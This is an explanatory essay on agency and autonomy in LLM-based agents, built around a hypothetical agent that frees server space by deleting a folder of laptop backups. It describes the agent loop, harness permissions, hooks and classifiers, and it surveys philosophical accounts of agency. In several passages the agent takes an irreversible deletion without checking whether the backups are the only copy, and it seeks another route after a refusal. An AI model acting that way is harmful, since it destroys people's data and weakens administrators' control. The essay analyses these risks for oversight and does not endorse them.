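# Agentic AI and the human role: what agency and autonomy mean when software perceives, evaluates and decides

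## How does an AI agent perceive, evaluate, decide and act?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that perceives an environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. This definition comes from the field's standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, and is broad enough to include a thermostat, whose sensor is a thermometer and whose actuator is a switch. Each input the agent receives is called a percept. An agent implements a function `f : P* → A` that maps everything it has perceived so far to its next action, where P* is the set of all possible sequences of percepts and A is the set of available actions. A simple thermostat needs only the latest percept, because it turns the heating on when the temperature is below 19 degrees and off otherwise.

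The AI agents that companies now use are a narrower class. They run on a large language model, a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives, and they pursue goals that a person states in ordinary words. Accounts differ on what else a system needs to count as an agent, but most include an agent loop, a cycle in which the system perceives, evaluates, decides and acts, and the result of each action becomes the next input. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, requires this loop for a system to count as an AI agent. In the report, an agent "plans" in the sense that it produces output people would associate with planning if a person had produced it, and such words do not imply human-like understanding. The same applies to "perceive", "evaluate" and "decide".

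An AI agent receives a goal and decides how to reach it as it works. Suppose a company's shared server is nearly full and an administrator wants to free 200 gigabytes. A chatbot that only answers would give advice and perhaps some commands, which the administrator would have to judge and run. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes chat assistants, which return text that the user must apply, from agents, which have tools and can act. A fixed script can also act. Every night, it might delete everything more than 90 days old from a temporary folder, whether or not the disk is full. But a programmer chose that criterion in advance, and anyone who reads the script knows what it will delete. An agent given only the goal decides which folders to inspect, what counts as unused and when to stop based on what it finds during the run, so the administrator cannot know beforehand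 which folder it will delete.

### Model, harness and context

The language model in such an agent only takes in text and puts out text, so it cannot delete anything itself. The harness, the software around the model, does the rest. It runs the model's loop, executes its tool calls and enforces its permissions. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is strictly speaking a harness with a Claude model inside it. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of how developers build these systems, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) argue that what an agent can reach, do and remember depends on the harness as well as the model, so the two have to be understood together.

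*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes one full pass through the loop in Codex, the company's coding agent. The harness first assembles the prompt, the text that the model will read. The prompt begins with a system message, definitions of the available tools and base instructions. It then gives a description of the sandbox (the limits on which files and networks the agent's commands can reach), guidance on when to ask the user for permission, any standing instructions, and the current folder. The user's request, such as the administrator's sentence about disk space, comes at the end of this long document, most of which somebody else wrote.

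A tool definition gives the tool's name, a description of what it does and the arguments it takes. The shell, a tool that runs commands on the computer, takes arguments such as the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit. The model reads all of this and generates its output in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The output is either a message to the user or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. If it is a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the call and its result to the end of the prompt, and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when the model's output contains a message and no tool call. That message may be a report on finished work or a question.

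Codex sends the model the full record on every pass. If each pass adds *k* tokens, *n* passes send a total of *k*(1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. Thirty passes that each add 1,000 tokens produce a record of 30,000 tokens but send 465,000. Bolin acknowledges this quadratic growth, and Codex reuses earlier computation for the unchanged part of the prompt to reduce the computation needed.

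The prompt describes the agent's permissions, but the harness enforces them, and that enforcement can have gaps. For example, the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, so tools that a user connects from outside have to supply their own safeguards.

### Freeing disk space, pass by pass

Suppose the server has 60 GB free and the administrator types, "The shared server is nearly full. Free at least 200 GB." The administrator already had one chance to shape the outcome when setting up the agent. According to *Agent loop*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, the person who configures an agent can approve some tools in advance, block others and restrict a tool to particular commands. An agent without permission to delete files could still find and report candidates for deletion.

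On the first pass, the model issues a shell command that lists the server's folders with their sizes and last-modified dates. The harness runs the command and returns the list. Three folders have not changed for more than a year: `site-2023` (40 GB), `audit-exports` (230 GB) and `laptop-backups` (260 GB). If the administrator has already approved read-only commands, the harness runs this one without pausing for approval. The administrator can still see the call and its result in the session.

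The second pass begins with reasoning in text. The model might write that the old website is too small to meet the target, that the audit exports may be records the company has to keep, and that the laptop backups are 22 months old and large enough on their own. It then calls a command to check whether any program has a file open in `laptop-backups`, and none has. Products differ in how much of the reasoning the administrator can read. In Codex, as Bolin's sample output shows, the reasoning comes back as a readable summary with an encrypted block attached. An administrator who knows something about those backups can step in here. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes two ways to do so. The Escape key cancels the running command at once, while a typed correction reaches the model after the current tool calls finish and before its next step.

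On the third pass the model issues a call to delete `laptop-backups`. The call is only a few lines of text, and the folder is untouched until the harness acts on it. This is the last point at which anyone can prevent the deletion. The harness can check the call against its rules, ask the administrator to approve it, or pass it to a hook, a small program the operator attaches to the loop that can block or rewrite a call. A hook could, for example, turn the deletion into a move to another disk. Zhou and colleagues describe two other common arrangements. One halts the agent only on signs of risk. The other reviews the action afterward, which is too late for a deletion without a backup.

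A program can do the check instead of a person. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in a mode where a program called a classifier sorts most calls into risky and acceptable, and blocks the risky ones without asking the user. A refusal does not end the run. Anthropic explains that the model receives the rejection as the result of its call and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. If an administrator rejects the deletion of `laptop-backups` without giving a reason, the agent may next propose deleting `audit-exports`.

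If the call is not blocked, the harness runs it. Pressing Escape partway through would save only the files the command had not yet reached. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it so that the user can undo the edit, but Anthropic notes that these snapshots cannot cover actions on remote systems. An administrator whose agent reaches the server over a network should assume that the deletion is final unless the company keeps its own copies.

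On the fourth pass the model checks the free space again, and the command returns 320 gigabytes. The fifth output ends the loop because it contains no tool call, only a message that the agent has deleted `laptop-backups` and met the target. In Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the stopping criterion is that Claude judges the task complete or needs more context. The administrator can also limit the number of passes or the spending, but such a limit applies regardless of what the agent is doing. A limit of two passes would have halted this run before the deletion, and a limit of three would have halted it just afterwards, before the agent could check the free space or report the result.

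### Where the four steps run together

In an agent built on a language model, the harness has separate machinery for perceiving and acting, but the model evaluates and decides in a single stream of text, with the reasoning first and the tool call after it. Research on automation divides a task into four similar stages that a designer can automate separately, whereas here no separate part receives the evaluation and chooses the action. The harness then executes the call. Nothing in the basic loop checks that the call follows from the reasoning, so the model could generate reasons to keep the backups and then a command to delete them. The textbook function, which maps each history to an action, also needs amending, because a language model samples its output and the same history can lead to a different action on another run.

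Perceiving and deciding are no easier to separate, because most of what an agent perceives is the result of its own earlier calls. In the disk example, the first command listed when each folder was last changed. People may still read a folder every week without changing it, and the last-access dates might have shown that. The model did not request those dates, so they played no part in what followed. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, count this among the properties that make agents hard to test. One of their scenarios is a naval system that maintains a shared picture of the situation at sea and chooses which radars, acoustic sensors and allied reports to query. They argue that this choice already gives the system a share in the decision, since it determines what information the commander can use.

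The harness also affects what the model perceives. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. When the record grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. Anthropic warns that this process may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. An administrator who typed "leave the audit folders alone" at the start of a long session therefore cannot count on the model still seeing that instruction later. Anthropic advises users to put lasting rules in a file that the harness supplies again with every request.

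Five passes is a short run by current standards. Recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites November measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Models do worse on work that calls for judgement. When METR had them design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Task lengths are also much shorter in everyday work inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) calculates that, at an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's measure are 33 times the task length in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times that in Google's.

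Longer runs leave more room for an early mistake to spread. If each of 100 steps had a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, and nothing caught the errors, the whole run would be right only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). In practice, each step builds on the one before. Richard and colleagues point out that variation therefore accumulates, so runs with identical starting inputs can end far apart. An agent can recover, though, because a failed command returns an error and the model can try something else on the next pass through the loop. This works only if errors show up. Reid and colleagues say agents are strong in software engineering because a program can check the output and mistakes surface quickly. The disk task only partly meets that condition. The agent can confirm the 320 gigabytes with one command, but no command will return an error if `laptop-backups` held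 the only copy of a former employee's files.

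## When does a system count as an agent and not just a device?

A thermostat is an agent under Russell and Norvig's textbook definition. So is a script that clears old files from a temporary folder every night, since it reads each file's age and acts on it. If the word applies this broadly, an administrator learns little from hearing that the program about to delete 260 GB from the company's server is an agent. Researchers have proposed stricter conditions but disagree about which ones matter, and a thermostat, a chess engine and the disk-space agent do not all meet the same ones.

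One standard account, which Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed in 2009, holds that a system must meet four conditions to be an agent. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) restates them for machine learning researchers. The system must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. It must be the source of its own actions, which is true of a bird flapping its wings but not of a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball. It must have a goal or norm that governs its dealings with the environment, and it must adapt what it does in light of that goal.

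A thermostat arguably counts as an agent because it has a casing, its switch turns the heating on, its goal is 19 degrees, and its output follows the temperature. One could object that the air in the room triggers the switch and that the goal belongs to whoever set the dial. A chess engine has a stronger claim to be the source of its moves, because a long computation inside the program produces them, though its programmers chose the goal of winning. For the disk-space agent, the hard part is deciding where to draw the boundary. The language model can delete `laptop-backups` only through the harness, so a boundary around the model alone leaves out the ability to delete anything. If the boundary also includes the permissions, part of the administrator's own decision lies inside the agent.

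### The intentional stance as a calculation

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people can predict what a system will do from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as a rational agent that acts on its beliefs and desires. He called the last strategy the intentional stance. On his view, a system has goals when attributing them helps people predict or understand what it does. Attributing a goal to a falling stone adds nothing, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why the stone's path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since its rule, "heat when the room is below the setting", is about as short as its goal, "keep the room near the setting". The stance helps with a chess engine, because an opponent who has never seen the code can expect the engine to take an undefended queen. It also helps with the disk-space agent. An administrator who assumes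 that the agent wants 200 GB and believes the laptop backups are stale can foresee the deletion, which nobody could work out from the model's billions of numerical weights.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this comparison into a calculation. Their observer sees only a system's inputs and outputs and weighs two families of explanation. A device is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent is a goal together with a more or less rational pursuit of it. Each family assigns a probability to the observed behaviour, averaged over all the rules or goals in the family. If the observer starts from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

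`P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)`

where G is the probability of the behaviour under the goal-pursuing family and D its probability under the device family.

Orseau and colleagues compared the two explanations for a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device explanation, the triangle chooses its next move from its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, or about 280 trillion fixed rules. Under the agent explanation, it heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some rate of mistakes. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation was about 940 times as probable as the device explanation. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was more than 200 million times as probable. A triangle that followed the walls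 also came out as a device, because one short rule about turning covers everything it did, even though an onlooker might say that it wanted to avoid walls. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still came out as an agent.

A program can count as an agent on this measure without looking ahead. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in the Go program AlphaGo. The network chooses a move from the current position without searching, but "it wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description of it than a list of its weights. The same reasoning favours calling a chess engine an agent. The result for the disk-space agent would depend on which goals the observer considers. Deleting `audit-exports` would also have freed 200 GB, so the goal of freeing space cannot by itself explain why the agent chose the laptop backups. The goal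 "free 200 GB without touching records" explains that choice better.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this method considers only what a system actually does. If a rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe, someone who observes only its behaviour might take it for an agent that aims to reduce the flow. The method also struggles when a system has few possible behaviours, because a description of its goal can then hardly be shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. The same difficulty arises if the cleaning script and the agent happen to delete the same old folder on the company's server one night, because their records of deletions are then identical.

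### Changing the world to see what changes

Kenton and colleagues propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose actions based on what it observes. A rock in a pipe does not meet this definition, because it would stay as it is if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit does, because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

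Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy. It ends up on the chosen side with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Finding the cheese is worth 1 to the mouse and missing it is worth 0, so the expected value of each choice is simply the chance of finding cheese:

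- Right: *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70
- Left: (1 − *p*)*q* + *p*(1 − *q*) = 0.225 + 0.075 = 0.30

The mouse goes right. The experimenter then moves the cheese so that *q* = 0.1, and the mouse learns of the change over repeated trials. The two values swap, and the mouse goes left. It would also go left if the cheese stayed put and the ice became so slippery that *p* fell to 0.25. The advantage of going right is (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1), which changes sign whenever one probability crosses one half and the other does not. A wind-up toy that always rolls right would have found the cheese 70% of the time in the original set-up, as often as the mouse. The experimenter can tell them apart only by making a change like these, after which the mouse goes left and the toy still rolls right.

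Further experiments can show what the mouse wants. If its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues build such tests into an algorithm that sorts the variables in a system into decisions, goals and everything else. They prove that the algorithm sorts variables correctly under demanding assumptions, including that the agents always choose optimally and that the experimenter can alter each part of the system in a way the agents can learn about.

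Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would adapt its behavior when its actions had different effects. An existing thermostat fails this test. If somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat most products of reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding good results, in the same way. The training process adapts, but the finished program has a frozen policy and usually does not. A chess engine with frozen move preferences would also fail. If stalemate began to count as a win, it would keep avoiding stalemate in winning positions, whereas an engine that searches ahead from a list of rules would play differently as soon as somebody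 changed the list.

The disk-space agent is harder to classify. Suppose the server now moves deleted folders to a recycle bin on the same disk, which frees no space. The nightly script keeps deleting folders. The agent checks the free space on its next pass, finds it is still 60 GB, and will probably try something else, such as emptying the bin. An administrator could also explain the change in the prompt. Kenton and colleagues note that language makes it easy to tell people that their actions now have different consequences, and the same is true of telling a language model. But the model's weights are as frozen as the chess engine's. One could say that it has always had a single policy with a branch for recycle bins, and only its input has changed. Whether the agent passes therefore depends on whether the observer treats the new information as changing the agent's policy or as another observation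 under the old one.

### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Abel and colleagues argue that every test of agency has this problem. Their argument runs as follows.

1. A system has agency if and only if it has a boundary, is the source of its actions, pursues a goal and adapts.
2. Nearly every agent allows several reasonable boundaries. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which belongs to the person in some activities and to the surroundings in others.
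3. Whether a system is the source of its actions can depend on which variables the observer includes in a causal model. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this about their own method.
4. Every system with outputs fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets 20 degrees fits the goal of setting 20 degrees, and a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill. An observer needs some further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to separate serious goals from empty ones.
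5. Whether a system adapts depends on which changes count. A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, which is adaptation in one sense, but the rule itself never changes.
6. Each condition therefore depends on a commitment that the observer brings, and so does agency, which consists of the conditions taken together.

They call the set of commitments a reference frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work, but the fourth step has mathematical support. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, define what it means for a system to behave as if it had beliefs and were trying to bring about some event. Every system in their framework has at least one such interpretation, although it may be trivial, and most have more than one. McGregor and colleagues treat an account of goals and an account of mechanism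 as two explanations of the same behaviour, whereas Orseau and colleagues treat them as competing explanations. They also show that a description in terms of goals and beliefs can fully specify a system's behaviour only if the system is deterministic, at least when it has unlimited memory. An agent that samples its output, as language models usually do, is not deterministic, so even a correct account of what the disk-space agent is trying to achieve may not be enough to predict which folder it will delete.

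Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their premises don't imply that anyone may call anything an agent. Several are limited to "many" or "nearly all" systems, or to the existence of cases where two plausible frames disagree. A rock could therefore still fail to count as an agent in every frame that anyone has reason to use. A result can also depend on the frame and still be right or wrong. A passenger's speed depends on whether one measures it from the train or from the platform, but there is a right answer after that choice. Likewise, the recycle-bin experiment has a definite outcome once an administrator has settled what counts as the agent and what counts as adapting.

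Abel and colleagues say that how to choose a frame remains an open question, though they mention predictive power as one candidate criterion. The reason for asking often narrows the choice. An administrator who wants to know what could disappear from the server has good reason to include the model, the harness and its permissions. A developer comparing two models in the same harness has reason to draw the boundary around the model. They may disagree about whether "it" is an agent while agreeing on everything that happens on the server.

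### Agency as a profile

A yes or no also hides differences between systems that pass. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes each system by its position on five dimensions. *Goal-directedness* is minimal when a system keeps returning to certain states despite disturbances, and high when it represents the value of outcomes separately from the actions that lead to them. *Autonomy*, in one of the word's several senses, starts with a system's ability to set itself in motion and grows as it relies more on what it has learned. *Efficacy* is the ability to affect the world without somebody else's mediation. *Planning* requires a learned grasp that some steps are worth taking for the sake of later ones. *Intentionality* is the ability to act for reasons. Applied to the three examples, the dimensions give roughly these profiles:

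| Dimension | Thermostat | Chess engine | Disk-space agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal | Minimal or higher, depending on design | At least minimal |
| Autonomy | Minimal: runs unprompted | None: waits for a game | None: waits for a prompt |
| Efficacy | High in its narrow task | None or low: gives advice or moves pieces on a virtual board | None to low, depending on permissions |
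| Planning | None | Present if learned, absent if programmers wrote it in | Present over short runs |
| Intentionality | None | None | Disputed |

The thermostat scores higher than the disk-space agent on two of Dung's five dimensions, autonomy and efficacy. Dung treats ChatGPT as lacking even minimal autonomy because it does nothing until prompted, and the disk-space agent also waits for a request. A thermostat, once installed, runs without further requests. It also acts on the physical world without help, which is how Dung defines high efficacy. This result is consistent with Dung's account, which does not place systems on a single scale from less agency to more.

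The administrator can change the agent's efficacy by changing its permissions, without changing the model. With read-only permissions, the agent lacks even minimal efficacy, because the administrator has to do the deleting. If it can delete folders under the administrator's supervision, its efficacy is low. The agent shows planning when it checks for open files before deleting a folder, because the check is useful only as preparation for the deletion.

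Intentionality is the hardest dimension to score. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, endorsing or revising them. Beliefs here are states that carry information, combine with different goals and change with new evidence. The disk-space agent's written reasoning about the three old folders looked much like this. But Dung also requires that the reasons cause the behaviour, and the basic agent loop does not guarantee that the written reasons caused the deletion.

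In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), a working paper updated in July 2026, computer scientist Joyce Chai and philosopher Peter Railton list seven capacities of an agent. An agent can represent its surroundings, its own state and its options; have goals; attach expected values to its options; choose and start an action; plan and monitor a sequence of actions; learn when results differ from expectations; and do all of this more or less independently. A motion-sensitive light switch has hardly any of these capacities, and a thermostat has only slightly more. Chai and Railton would call a robot vacuum cleaner an agent with a low profile on these capacities, because it learns a map of the room and starts itself when dust builds up. At the other end of the range, they discuss AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and improved as its developers removed human input.

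Chai and Railton list learning separately, whereas Dung folds it into autonomy and planning. The difference matters for the disk-space agent, which can learn from the free-space reading during a run that a deletion has failed. Its weights do not change, so next month's run begins without that lesson unless someone has written it into a file the agent will read. Chai and Railton also note that people still set the goals of most current AI agents and let the agents work out sub-goals and plans. Here the administrator set the 200 GB target, and the agent decided to meet it by deleting the laptop backups.

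Neither list includes weights or a threshold, so a profile alone is not enough to decide whether a system is an agent. Choosing the dimensions is also a choice of frame. But a profile lets people debate each entry separately and check most entries by experiment.

### Do language models act intentionally?

Some philosophers think that no score on such dimensions would make today's systems agents in the sense that matters. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues from moral responsibility. A person can answer for a lie, but not in the same way for knocking something over during an epileptic seizure. On this view, responsibility therefore requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does. To do that, the agent must be able to take actions as its own and must have intrinsic intentionality, which means having states that are about something for the agent itself. Someone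 who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there is none is mistaken, whereas a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is only malfunctioning, because its users supply the meaning of the reading. Keshet holds that acting with such commitment is the free will that responsibility needs, and that language models are not proper subjects of moral responsibility because they lack both of these abilities.

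Most of the dispute concerns the claim that language models lack these two things. Keshet points out that a model computes probabilities for the next token and samples from them, and that randomness is not authorship. If a second run deletes `audit-exports` instead of `laptop-backups`, the difference does not show that the agent chose either. But a harness can usually be set to take the most probable token every time, which removes the random draw and still leaves open what the model's computation amounts to.

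Keshet's account of training is also incomplete for current agents. Keshet describes models that learn to predict human text and says that sampling plays no part in training. Developers now commonly add reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own attempts and training reinforces the ones that score well. The results of the model's outputs therefore help shape it, which brings it closer to meeting Dung's condition for planning. Keshet denies that these results mean anything to the model, and reinforcement learning does not show that they do.

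Functionalists, who identify mental states by their causal roles, would look for the answer in the model's internal organisation. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. That is a good reply to someone who cares only about outward behaviour, but functionalists also care about the internal processes that link inputs to outputs. They will accept Keshet's conclusion only if they already agree that meaning requires more than the right causal roles, and no experiment with the disk-space agent will settle whether it does.

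*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) reaches a similar verdict from biology. Barandiaran co-wrote the 2009 account, which is more demanding in its original version than in the restatement by Abel and colleagues. The original has three conditions, because it treats having norms and adapting to them as one. More importantly, it requires that an agent produce or sustain itself, and that its norms arise from what it needs in order to continue. The model case is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Its metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from the water, and also makes sugar good for it and poison bad. A thermostat fails these conditions, and so does a chess engine, because losing a game does it no harm.

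Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models do not meet these conditions either, because people and machines outside the model maintain it and its developers set its training objectives. They allow that tools, memory and planning routines make a model more of a source of its own activity, since its outputs then shape its later inputs, but they do not think this makes up for the conditions it fails. In their terms, a model performs operations, which outsiders define by an end state, rather than actions, which the agent itself defines. Some of their evidence is out of date, such as their claim that a model never notices a mistake unless somebody prompts it, since current agents often change course after a failed command. Their main argument does not depend on that claim, because a full server still harms the company and not the disk-space agent.

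A critic can ask why agency should require a stake in one's own survival. Barandiaran and Almendros grant that theories which explain the mind as information processing can treat language models as agents. Barandiaran and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose work the two discuss, mean different things by "agency" when they describe such systems. Floridi describes them as agency without intelligence. Facal (2026) reports in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* that Barandiaran suggested almost the reverse, intelligence without agency, at a symposium in May 2026.

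Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, reject the assumption, shared by most of these accounts, that agency is something an individual system has. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they treat it as a status that people give one another and that depends on accountability. Their scheme combines flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, composing it to achieve something and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers being open to praise and blame, having rights to act and having duties. They applied the scheme to six definitions of an agent from 1990s AI research. All six included control and composition, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included any element of accountability. They also ask whether anyone would seriously blame or praise today's agents, which do not keep learning from experience after training.

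Timaite and Castelle worry that a company could use talk of agency to shift blame from itself to its software. That is a good reason to be suspicious when a vendor says that "the agent" deleted the files. But they may be wrong to dismiss all talk of increasing agency as meaningless. Accountability may depend on how people treat a system, but flexibility in their scheme depends largely on what the system can do. An agent that finds another route after a refusal has more of that flexibility than a script that stops, whatever people call either one.

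### What oversight needs from the word

Much of the work of building and supervising AI agents doesn't depend on settling these disputes. It needs a thin sense of agency, in which a system selects actions towards a goal in light of what it perceives, without a person specifying each one. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) uses the term roughly this way, for systems that analyse new situations and take actions that nobody defined beforehand. Facal reports that at the May symposium, the AI researcher Tegan Maharaj argued that many questions of safety and governance do not require consciousness. If an agent deletes files that have no backup, the company loses them whether or not the agent meant anything by it. To prevent such a deletion, the administrator has to know what the agent can access, what it tends to do after a refusal and how it responds to new information.

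Using the thin sense is risky because people start to assume the thick one, which includes intentions, commitments and the ability to answer for one's actions. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi told the symposium that language models have no beliefs or desires, and that the more immediate danger is that people will treat them as if they did and trust them too much. An administrator who reads "these backups are no longer needed" as a colleague's considered judgement may check less carefully than one who reads it as text a model generated from a list of dates.

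Some questions need the thick sense of agency, such as whether an agent could share the blame with the people and companies behind it when control fails, or whether it can take over judgement or only produce good answers. Marion Korosec-Serfaty, who studies how professionals use AI, argued at the symposium that judgement is an accountable activity which the person judging can justify and defend. Only some questions about refusals need the thick sense. An administrator can test when the disk-space agent declines to delete a folder without knowing whether it objects to anything, but calling the refusal a moral stand credits the agent with a commitment of its own. The philosopher Jeff Sebo, another speaker, connected moral status and responsibility more closely with intentional agency, which involves beliefs and desires, and with rational agency, which adds reflection on them, than with minimal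 goal-directed behaviour. Sebo advised asking which capacities matter for the question at hand instead of whether AI systems are "really" agents.

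## What does it mean to call an agent autonomous?

On Dung's autonomy dimension, a thermostat ranks above the disk-space agent because it runs without waiting for a request. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) reports that autonomy in robotics usually means the ability to operate for a long time without a human operator, and the thermostat ranks higher by that measure too. But people who call the disk-space agent autonomous usually mean that it chose for itself which folder to delete. The word has several other senses, and the same system can be autonomous in one sense but not in another.

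### Managing alone and being left alone

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, distinguish two everyday senses of autonomy. *Self-sufficiency* is the ability to take care of oneself, as when French speakers call a person who can live independently *autonome*. *Self-directedness* is freedom from outside control, as in an autonomous region, which may still buy all its electricity from a neighboring country.

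A machine may be able to do more by itself than it is allowed to do, or less. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more than NASA let them. A large team of engineers directed them in detail because a failure would have cost so much. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance, and they call the opposite mistake, leaving a machine free to act in a situation it can't handle, over-trust. If the disk-space agent can reliably tell abandoned backups from company records, an administrator who approves every command by hand wastes much of its usefulness. Letting it delete folders overnight is over-trust if it can't make that distinction. An agent with little ability and little freedom is a burden. Even when an agent has plenty of both, people work badly with it if they can't tell what it is doing or why.

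Self-sufficiency also depends on the situation. A thermostat works well in a house, but its designers did not build it to work outdoors in Antarctica. The disk-space agent judges folders by when somebody last changed them. This works on a server where people keep editing the files they need, but fails on one where they mostly read old files. An administrator who copies the agent unchanged, with the same permissions, from the first server to the second goes from reasonable trust to over-trust.

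### Learning and self-government

In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook, Russell and Norvig use the word in another sense. They say an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts. They illustrate this with two insects. A dung beetle plugs its nest with a ball of dung, and if somebody takes the ball away, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. A sphex wasp drags a caterpillar to her burrow, then goes inside to check the burrow. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches while she is inside, the wasp goes back to the dragging step, even after dozens of interruptions. Evolution built an assumption into each insect, and neither can learn that the assumption has failed.

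The nightly cleaning script runs unattended for years but, like the dung beetle, lacks autonomy in this sense. The disk-space agent is harder to classify. It responds to what it finds on the server, but its knowledge of which folders tend to be disposable comes from training. That knowledge is not quite the designer's, because nobody wrote it in by hand, but the agent did not acquire it on this server either. Russell and Norvig do not require complete autonomy from the start, since an agent with neither built-in knowledge nor experience would have to act at random.

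Writers on AI governance still rely on this definition, according to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), which draws on 21 scholarly works. It works poorly if they want to identify systems that nobody is watching, because an agent can learn a great deal under constant supervision and an unsupervised script can learn nothing.

Philosophers usually require more than learning for autonomy, which Kant described as giving oneself the law. *Fully autonomous AI* (Totschnig, 2019) contrasts this with the usage in AI research, where an autonomous agent works without human guidance towards a goal that somebody else has fixed. A self-driving car, for example, chooses how to respond to traffic but not whether to drive. Many writers on AI risk think an artificial agent could not rationally change its final goal, because doing so would be a poor way to achieve that goal. Totschnig replies that this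 view rests on questionable assumptions about goals and values, and that an AI with a general understanding of the world and of itself might well come to change its final goal. He claims only that such an AI is possible, not that anyone could build one today.

Even among people, it is unclear what governing oneself requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) sets out four kinds of account:

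- *Coherence.* People govern themselves when their motives fit their own view of what they are doing. An addict with no objection to the addiction can qualify, because the origin of the attitudes is irrelevant.
- *Responsiveness to reasons.* Their motives must respond to a sufficiently wide range of reasons for and against what they do.
- *Responsiveness to reasoning.* They must be able to evaluate their motives in light of their other beliefs and desires, and to adjust them. Someone whose indoctrination removed this ability would in effect be under the government of "programmers".
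- *Incompatibilism.* Nobody is self-governing if causes outside their control fully explain what they do.

The disk-space agent comes closest to autonomy on the second account, because it would probably leave the laptop backups alone if it found a notice that a court had ordered the company to keep them. On the third, it can criticise its plan in writing and change it, but it is doubtful that it can question the aims its training gave it. On the first, its training would not disqualify it, but it would need a point of view of its own, which raises again the dispute about whether language models have intentions. On the fourth, it is not autonomous, and if determinism is true, neither is anyone else. None of the accounts is about supervision, and a prisoner under guard can still act for her own reasons.

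### Autonomous from whom, and about what?

The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi treats autonomy as a relation. *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (Castelfranchi, 1995) distinguishes between an agent's autonomy from the environment's stimuli and its autonomy from other agents. Lecture slides from 2011, *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, add a context and a goal to the relation, so that X is autonomous from Y in some context and for some goal. X may still depend on Z for the same goal, or on Y for a different one.

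The disk-space agent can pick a folder without the administrator's help, but it depends on the harness to run every command. Depending on others can also make an agent more autonomous. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004) observe in *Founding Autonomy* that acting within an organisation limits an agent's autonomy but may also supply powers and resources that increase it. For example, if the company gives the agent access to its catalogue of backups, the agent has to follow the rules for using it but no longer has to ask the administrator whether a second copy of a folder exists.

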